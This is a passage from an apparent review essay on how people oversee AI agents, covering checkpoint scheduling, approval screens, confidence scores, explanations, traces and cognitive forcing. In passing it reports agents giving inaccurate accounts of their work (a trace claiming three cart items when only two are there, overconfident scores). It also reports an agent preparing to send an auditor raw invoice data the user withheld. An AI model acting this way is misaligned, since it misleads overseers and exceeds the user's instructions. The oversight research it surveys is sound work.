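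Zhou and colleagues' model finds the *checkpoints*, the steps at which the agent pauses for confirmation, that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. Let *V*(*i*) be that time when the reviewer has verified everything up to step *i*. If the next checkpoint comes after step *j*, the expected time is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = *t*_confirm + *S* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *t*_correct + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

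The reviewer always spends *t*_confirm on the check. With probability *S*, all the steps since *i* are right and the task continues from *j*. Otherwise, some step *m* is the first wrong one, with probability *F*(*m*), and the sum covers every possible *m*. The reviewer then spends *D*(*m*) inspecting steps *i* + 1 to *m*, explains the mistake, and waits *R*(*m*) while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. Step *m* − 1 is now the last one known to be right, so the remaining time is *V*(*m* − 1). *V*(*i*) is the smallest *T*[*i*, *j*] over all possible *j*. The agent's first run through the task doesn't appear in the formula because it takes the same time under any schedule.

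Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards. There is always a check after the final step, so there is nothing to choose when only one step remains. With two steps left, the program compares two options using the value it has just calculated, and it continues this way back to the start. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules but only 136 pairs of *i* and *j*, so the calculation is quick. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program can run again on the remaining steps.

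### A two-step task

Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time, and every check, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. This example leaves out correction time, as Zhou and colleagues do when they compute schedules, because every error needs correcting no matter when the reviewer finds it.

Take the second step by itself, with the first already verified. The check costs 1. One time in ten the step is wrong, which adds 1 to inspect it and 1 to redo it, and then the reviewer must check again:

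*V* = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + *V*), so *V* = 1.33

Now take the whole task with one check at the end, and call its expected time *X*. If step 1 is wrong (10%), the reviewer inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the reviewer is back at the start. If only step 2 is wrong (9%), the reviewer inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the second step still needs verifying:

*X* = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + *X*) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), so *X* = 1.88

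With a check after each step, the expected time *Y* is

*Y* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (2 + *Y*), so *Y* = 2.67

The same equations give the other rows of this table:

| Success per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 61.8% | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

One check at the end is faster whenever each step succeeds more than about 62% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewer keeps the same strategy after an error. In the full model, the reviewer can switch strategies, which improves the slower options to 2.59 at a 90% success rate and 8.25 at 50%, but they are still slower.

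Here, an unnecessary check adds 42% at the higher success rate, while leaving out a check at the lower rate adds only 6%. This is partly because a two-step task leaves little to redo. In a longer task, one early mistake can make fifteen otherwise good steps useless.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on three tasks, once with checkpoints placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. They kept the agent's speed and errors the same in both conditions so that only the timing of the checks differed.

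| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Playing Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Overall, average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most didn't find the checkpoints disruptive.

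Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. If there is room for only one extra check, it should probably come early, when there is also the most doubt about whether the agent has understood the request.

The 13.54% saving comes from paired trials that all contained an error. Each participant also had one trial without an error, but the comparison excluded it. When nothing goes wrong, extra checks can only add time. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would run without an error, so the average saving in use would be smaller than in the experiment.

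Users spent 78% of the measured time waiting for the agent to execute, 13% confirming and 9% diagnosing. Checkpoints saved time mainly by reducing the work the agent had to redo, although people spent more time confirming. A user who answers email while the agent runs will care about three extra interruptions, but may not care about waiting an extra half a minute.

A single check at the end was also a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues did simulate schedules with randomly placed checks, and their own schedule matched or slightly beat the best of these. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the model, so it shows that the program solves the problem as stated, not that people behave as the model assumes.

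### Reviewers who look and don't see

The model is based on the assumption that reviewers will recognise a wrong result when they look at it. Even in the first study, which had eight participants, people failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In three of those trials, all in Overcooked, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first bad step, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

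At 90% success per step, 19% of first attempts at the two-step task contain an error. If the reviewer noticed only half of these errors, about one finished task in ten would be wrong. The measured time per task would still improve, because the reviewer wouldn't spend time fixing the errors they missed.

A missed error also makes later checks harder. In the model, everything before an approved checkpoint counts as correct, so when the reviewer notices a problem, they start searching after the last approval, which is the wrong place if the error came earlier.

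*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes three things that a checkpoint log would mix up: how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they found and dealt with the defect. The participants supervised an agent through six programming tasks, some with an obvious planted defect, some with a silent one and some with none. Someone who opens the code and runs extra tests counts as having checked, but their oversight is effective only if the defect is gone.

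Choosing a different oversight strategy may do more to prevent errors than to help people catch them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to intervene as much once such an action was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that the moment called for judgment, so a well-placed pause is of little use if people can't distinguish it from the others.

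*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative web designs, such as hidden terms and preselected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent. But the split screen made them divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, and several said their focus had narrowed. They were happy to delegate routine steps but not payments, which is roughly where the expected-value rule would have the system ask for approval.

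### Harm and attention

The model measures an error by the time needed to redo the work. This works for a mistake in a shopping cart before payment, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit booking the wrong flight, emailing the wrong person or deleting a file. They suggest that future versions include money and risk, and make some checkpoints mandatory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

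A designer could first put a stop before each action that is both serious and hard to undo, then let the program place other checks between these stops. This could work without changing the mathematics much. The stop must come before the action, whereas an ordinary checkpoint reviews steps the agent has already taken.

The model also counts the time each check takes but leaves out any effect on the next check. Repeated prompts wear down attention, and the Singapore Consensus reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard this as a central weakness of approval prompts. In the example of the folder without a backup, the programmer catches half of the mistaken deletions and a check saves 6 minutes. If 20 harmless prompts beforehand reduce the catch rate to 30%, the check saves only 3.6 minutes. Each harmless prompt has then reduced the time saved by about 7 seconds, in addition to the 2 seconds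 it took to click. The figures are invented, but any such effect means that the system should show fewer prompts than the model recommends, and that the low-value ones should be removed first.

### When errors become rare

Zhou and colleagues justified frequent checks partly by citing success rates of 30% to 60% on long computer tasks, but those figures come from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 and are badly out of date. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems, each dependent on the previous answer. Working step by step with the full history, it got every problem right in 65 of 70 chains, which implies about 99.5% success per step. Mathematics isn't the same as clicking through a website, but this rate is much higher than the 87.5% to 93% in Zhou's experiment.

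More reliable agents need far fewer checkpoints. In Zhou's simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when the agent succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when it succeeds 99% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues derive a simple formula for how many steps an agent should take between checks. If *ε* is the chance of an error at each step and *K* is the work a check takes, measured in agent steps, then checking every *k* steps adds *K*/*k* to the work per step. An error sends the agent back to the last check, which adds about *ε* × *k* per step. When errors are rare, the total is smallest when *k* is about √(*K*/*ε*), so errors that are 100 times rarer make the best gap about ten times longer. In a test on arithmetic chains with GPT-6 Astra, they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the spacings they tried, those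 with the lowest totals were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, doubling each time the work per check quadrupled.

The checker in that test was a program that never missed an error, but longer gaps between checks are a problem for a human reviewer. If a check takes as much effort as one step and 10% of steps fail, the best schedule has a check about every three steps, and 27% of checks find an error. If 0.1% of steps fail, the best gap is about 31 steps, and only 3% of checks find an error. The reviewer then has about ten times as much to read at each check and much less reason to expect a mistake.

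Longer gaps between checks save effort only if part of the effort of each check is fixed, such as dealing with the interruption. If the effort is entirely proportional to the number of steps, the law no longer holds and checking every step is best, because the reviewer has to read everything anyway. Human checking probably involves both fixed and proportional effort. In Zhou's experiment, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checkpoints, when people had fewer steps to consider.

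Errors also come in clusters. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's rate of wrong answers varied sharply between points in a chain. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, their program moved more of the checks there. *CURA* (2026) uses an agent's screenshots and software calls to raise an alarm during the task, instead of scheduling checks in advance. When errors are rare, this seems a better use of a reviewer's time than a pause every 31 steps, provided that the alarm detects the kinds of error that matter.

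Some approval prompts remain useful as agents become more reliable. In the opening example, a one-minute check before deleting the folder without a backup is worthwhile if more than 0.33% of such deletions are wrong. For the email to 2,000 customers, the threshold is 0.067%. If the agent improves until 0.1% of either action is wrong, the programmer can stop checking these deletions but should still read the email. This assumes the programmer still catches half of the errors. If errors have become so rare that the programmer now catches only one in ten, checking the email is no longer worth a minute either, although a wrong one would still mean 50 hours of work. A one-hour delay before the email goes out, with a way to cancel it, might then protect the company better than another prompt.

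## What the reviewer should be shown

An agent can ask for approval at the right moment and still get a careless one if the screen leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to check a set of supplier invoices and then send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

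The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A conventional approval prompt therefore gives the user no reason to refuse, and one click sends the auditor the data the user wanted to withhold.

To catch this, the user needs to see their original request in their own words, because people forget what they asked for. The screen should also show the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient, and its effect, which here is that raw rows would leave the company. The user also needs evidence of that effect they can check, such as the earlier step in which the agent copied the rows.

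Most displays show only some of this. The table gives examples of six of them for the invoice case, with invented wording. A *trace* is the record of an agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons.

| Display | What the user sees | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare command | "Send report.csv to the auditor" | What the file contains, and whether that is allowed |
| Preview | The contents of report.csv | Whether the original request allowed these contents |
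| Confidence score | "96% sure" | What the agent is sure of |
| Explanation | "The auditor needs this file to complete the review" | Whether that is true, and whether it matters |
| Cited sources | Links to the invoices and the original request | Which lines to compare |
| Full trace | Every step, including the copying of the rows | Which of the steps matters |

A preview would probably work best here, since anyone who opened the file would see individual invoices instead of totals. For the programmer whose agent wants to delete a folder, a useful preview would list the files, when someone last opened them, and whether a backup exists. But previews work only when the problem is visible in the item being previewed. If the agent had calculated a harmless-looking figure from data that must not leave the company, the user could not tell from the figure where it came from.

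The preview must also match what the agent then does. Hossain and colleagues want the software to check again if the details change after the review, so that a user can't approve one file and have the agent send another.

### What a confidence score means to the reader

Users can interpret a confidence score in different ways, even though it takes up only one line and looks precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) asked eight chatbot users what such a score meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

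The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with cautious or confident wording, or nothing. Confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, but the differences were small and largely disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Before learning this, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at an average of 3.78 and 3.63 respectively on a five-point scale.

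A model's confidence score may be unreliable. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a language model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it gave a number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request for a score, without changing its meaning, could change the score enough to alter a threshold-based decision. If a designer sets an agent to ask for approval when its confidence is below 95%, a trivial edit to the instructions may therefore change which cases it asks about.

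People still act on these certainty scores. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The researchers balanced the claims so that the displayed certainty did not predict whether the verdict was right. Participants had reason to expect the score to be informative, and they used the verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low.

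A well-tested confidence score is still useful for deciding which outputs to check first, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* recommends roughly this use. The score is much less useful for judging a proposed action. An agent could be 96% sure, and right, that report.csv is the file the auditor would find most helpful, but that doesn't establish whether the user agreed to send it.

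### Why explanations persuade

Many early studies could not show whether explanations help reviewers more than a number such as a confidence score. Explanations should help more, because reviewers can spot a wrong answer by its bad reasoning, and the results seemed to confirm this. But the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

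Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument. People with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence. The explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

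Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that explanations can fail to reduce overreliance because checking them often takes about as much effort as doing the task. If a reviewer has to read a whole passage to find out whether an AI's account of it is fair, the explanation saves no effort, and accepting the answer unread is still the easiest option. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only when they make checking much easier.

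Researchers ran five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that recommended exits from mazes. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its route, and whenever its exit was wrong, the route ran through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, because following a coloured line is far quicker than solving the maze. A written route ("left, left, up") didn't have this benefit. In another of the studies, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them more money. Most experiments use pretend stakes, so this is better evidence that people check more carefully when mistakes have real consequences for them.

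This supports the view that light checking is often a sensible use of effort, and it gives designers a goal. The coloured outline on a CT scan works a little like the highlighted route, because the radiologist can look straight at the region and see whether there is a bleed. The outline doesn't help the radiologist find a bleed that the tool has missed.

Wrong answers were unusually easy for reviewers to spot in the mazes, however, because each came with a route that visibly crossed a wall. A language model can write a fluent justification of a wrong answer that contains no such obvious error.

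Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious AI. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers was so high to begin with because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

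Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

### Faster checks that miss more

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared giving reviewers an explanation with giving them the source text. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

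The last two columns below are approximate and follow from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report.

| Group | Time per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A manager who compared only accuracy and speed would choose the explanation, even though people who saw it missed well over half of the errors.

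Judged by accuracy alone, the explanation would look even more attractive with a better tool. If these rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, accuracy after review would be about 95% with the explanation, 90% with the article and 84% with the three paragraphs. The explanation would lead to higher accuracy mainly because people who read it changed so few of the AI's answers. As with the hypothetical reviewer in the first section, the higher accuracy is an advantage only if a missed error does no more harm than a wrong rejection.

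Some of the 60% may be due to how the researchers introduced the explanation. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer, but they had instructed the model to justify it. Sometimes the model produced an argument against a wrong answer anyway. People who believed they were reading an independent check had some reason to rely on it. But companies describe their products in much the same way, and a designer who adds a second model as a "checker" should make sure it isn't justifying the first model's answers instead of checking them.

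One alternative is to have the model argue both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most participants to solve. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
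|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning text both persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided explanations, but people who saw the reasoning text accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. People who saw arguments for and against the answer did best when it was wrong. But with only 25 people per group, their seven-point improvement over people who saw no explanation is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

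The idea deserves a larger trial because it would suit approval prompts well. In the invoice case, the argument against might be that the file contains individual invoices but the user asked for totals.

Asking reviewers which display they find helpful is a poor way to choose one. Participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, in 83% of cases, although they also accepted wrong answers most often when shown it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers inserted errors into chains of reasoning, and readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion.

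### Evidence within reach

Sources worked better than explanations in Kim's experiment. Without an explanation, adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When an explanation accompanied the links, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9%.

This happened even though people clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of cases. Those who clicked could find the correct answer, because the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when the AI was wrong. Others found an answer more credible because it had links. Links to irrelevant or invented pages would reassure those people just as much, but would not lead anyone to the correct answer.

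Few people look at sources in ordinary chatbots either. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform tested. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

The effort of following a link seems to be part of why people don't check evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, the documents behind each AI verdict opened in the same window, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three never opened any. These participants were paid and their only task was to assess claims, so a busy clerk won't be as diligent. *The Decision to Verify* found that whether people check depends more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer they are given. Still,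 putting the evidence in the same window is one of the easier improvements a designer can make.

Explanations did less harm in this setting. Participants used 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the system's uncertainty, but the differences were not significant. The explanations quoted the documents, so readers could compare the two. But explanations made participants less thorough. They opened all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

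The best evidence to show a reviewer is probably a short passage beside the statement it supports. Warren and Eser's interviewees preferred quoted excerpts to links, and in Irons's experiment people worked faster with three paragraphs than with the full article and caught at least as many errors. Excerpts are weaker when an answer summarises a whole document, because three paragraphs can't show, for example, that a list of threats to an animal is complete. In those cases the reviewer also needs easy access to the full text.

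### Reading an agent's trace

A full trace solves the problem of missing evidence by including nearly everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use one, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

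In the initial study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The trace could also be false. One participant read in it that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it, but the cart held only two.

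The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make because an agent can visit the right website, follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. A flowchart shows the plan but not the misreading. But people who saw only the list felt lost, and went back to the full trace more often to find out what had happened.

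For the final study, the researchers combined the two. Their new screen listed each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the assumptions below, and linked every item to the relevant line of the trace and the relevant screenshot. They compared it with the ordinary trace:

- People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, 95% confidence interval −1.54 to 0.12).
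- Accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement (*g* = 0.18, −0.52 to 0.94).
- People who missed an error were more confident in their judgment, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.64 (*g* = 0.85, 0.01 to 1.88).

Of these three effects, only the increase in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and only barely. Twelve people are too few for firm conclusions about any of the effects, but the evidence that the screen did harm is, if anything, slightly stronger than the evidence that it helped.

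The ticks may be the cause. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. It would be safer to reserve ticks for requirements that something other than the agent has confirmed. The study may also have understated the screen's benefit, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves.

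The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. The aquarium's prices depended on the day and on whether the visitors lived in Washington State. The agent assumed they didn't, and only two participants in the initial study noticed. No evidence could have settled this, because the answer depended on the family. Participants also wanted the display to distinguish information that contradicted a requirement from information the agent had never found. That would make at least some errors of omission visible, which an ordinary list of completed steps can't do.

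### The same facts, put together

A trace usually mixes a software log of the agent's actions with the agent's own account of them, and the shopping cart example shows why the difference matters. Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that relies only on the log. Separate software records each tool call and tracks which data each file came from.

In the invoice case, the screen quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below it are the exact transfer and the history of report.csv, with the relevant steps highlighted and ready to open. Just above the buttons is one statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user has to compare this statement with the restriction and decide, since the screen doesn't label the transfer a violation.

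Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
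| Details, original request and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger and the log contained the same facts, so the drop in unsafe approvals from 32.5% with the log to 24.2% with the ledger isolates the effect of organising them. After adjustment, the ledger's rate was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Better organisation may therefore prevent many unsafe approvals or none. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision.

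The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

Participants always saw correct statements, so the study can't show what happens when the ledger is wrong. In a separate test without participants, the tracking software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the sentence above the buttons may not open the history when that sentence leaves something out. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want a further study with deliberately wrong summaries.

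The ledger also takes twice as long to read as a short description and leads people to refuse more safe requests. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which makes these wrong refusals look less important than they would be if unsafe requests were rare. If only 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description, but reviewers would also refuse about 58 more safe requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. That is roughly 19 wrong refusals and an hour and a half of reading for each additional unsafe action stopped. The ledger is worth the extra time and refusals when the file holds every supplier's bank details, but not when it holds something as minor as a lunch order.

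## Whether people should judge before they see the AI's answer

A clear interface doesn't help much if the reviewer has already settled on the AI's answer. A recommendation can influence how a person interprets everything they read afterwards, so designers have tried hiding it, delaying it, or making people do some work before they can accept it. Researchers call these features *cognitive forcing*. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause is meant to interrupt a doctor's first guess.

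| Design | What the reviewer does | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may change their own | Give the reviewer an independent conclusion, and a reason to look again if the two differ |
| On request | Clicks a button to see the AI's answer | Make the reviewer read advice they asked for, and avoid resistance to advice they didn't |
| Delay | Waits, for example 30 seconds, before the answer appears | Let the reviewer form a guess and use the AI's explanation to test it |
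| Written reason | Explains a decision before it takes effect | Expose decisions that have no reason behind them |
| Matched warning | Sees a stronger warning when the AI is more likely to be wrong | Direct effort to the cases that need it |

Only the matched warning gives the reviewer new information. The other designs are meant to change how much thought the reviewer gives to the existing evidence.

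The medical evidence for cognitive forcing was already mixed. Some studies found that it improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce medical students' errors.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people on an online work platform. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap. It was wrong on a quarter of the meals because it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with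 the photograph could see what was missing.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right on all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
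| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better.

Across all meals, forcing people to think made no significant difference. Since it helped on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, it probably did some harm on the rest. A rough estimate from the averages is that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% if the design forced them to think. At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. The hypothetical reviewer in the first section had the same problem, catching errors but changing even more right answers to wrong ones.

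The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no reason from this experiment to prefer answering first to a delay. The delay was also fake, with a message on the screen that the AI was "processing the image". Paid participants with nothing else to do may well have studied the photograph while they waited, whereas a nurse would probably have gone to do something else.

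Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but average differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were small and not significant. Most of the evidence for a trade-off is a correlation, with participants who trusted and liked the system more doing worse when the AI was wrong. Causation could partly run the other way, because someone who spots a tool's mistakes has good reason to like it less.

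Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among those who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole swap right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, a change that was not statistically significant. Both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to remove, rising from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Forcing seems to have helped more people in both groups notice the error, but the first group was better at repairing it.

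### First or second opinion

Doctors' first answers about a diagnosis should be more useful than most people's first answers about carbohydrates, because doctors know more about their subject. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had set up for diagnosis. Twenty-seven clinicians saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and then had to revise or keep their answers.

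Clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The 3-point gap between 85% and 82% was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The AI working alone scored at least as well as either group. When advice is that good, anchoring on it usually helps, so a trial like this one will tend to favour whichever order anchors people more. It can't show much about how well people catch the AI's errors.

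The order affected the AI too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The clinicians had typed their diagnoses into the chat, and these influenced the model's analysis even though its instructions were to disregard them. A second opinion is of little use if it copies the first, so the software should produce the AI's answer from the case alone, store it, and reveal it once the reviewer has answered. The CT tool doesn't have this problem, because it analyses the scan without input from the radiologist.

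*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments that varied when people saw the AI's answer. In one, 623 lay people tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with an AI that was right 83% of the time. In the other, 153 primary care physicians tried to name the skin disease in a photograph, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Everyone answered twice. Half answered alone and then with the AI's suggestion, and half answered with the suggestion and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy hardly differed between the two orders in either experiment.

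The case for having people answer before they see the AI's answer rests on the share of participants who were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was. Showing the AI's answer first raised that share by 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who also got an explanation written by a language model.

The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, or about 19 per group, so the 19-point difference amounts to about four people. The measure also suits this task poorly. Unaided, the physicians' first choice was right for only 11.5% of photographs, and each physician saw two or three on which the AI was wrong. At that rate, most would have missed all of these without any AI and still have been counted as deferential.

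In the 2025 preprint, Xu and colleagues call this result "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. In the abstract of the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, as listed by Stanford University, they write only that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI's own account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, makes a stronger claim, that doctors can catch AI errors because they think for themselves first. The final accuracy figures don't show this, though it may be true.

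### An AI that kept getting worse

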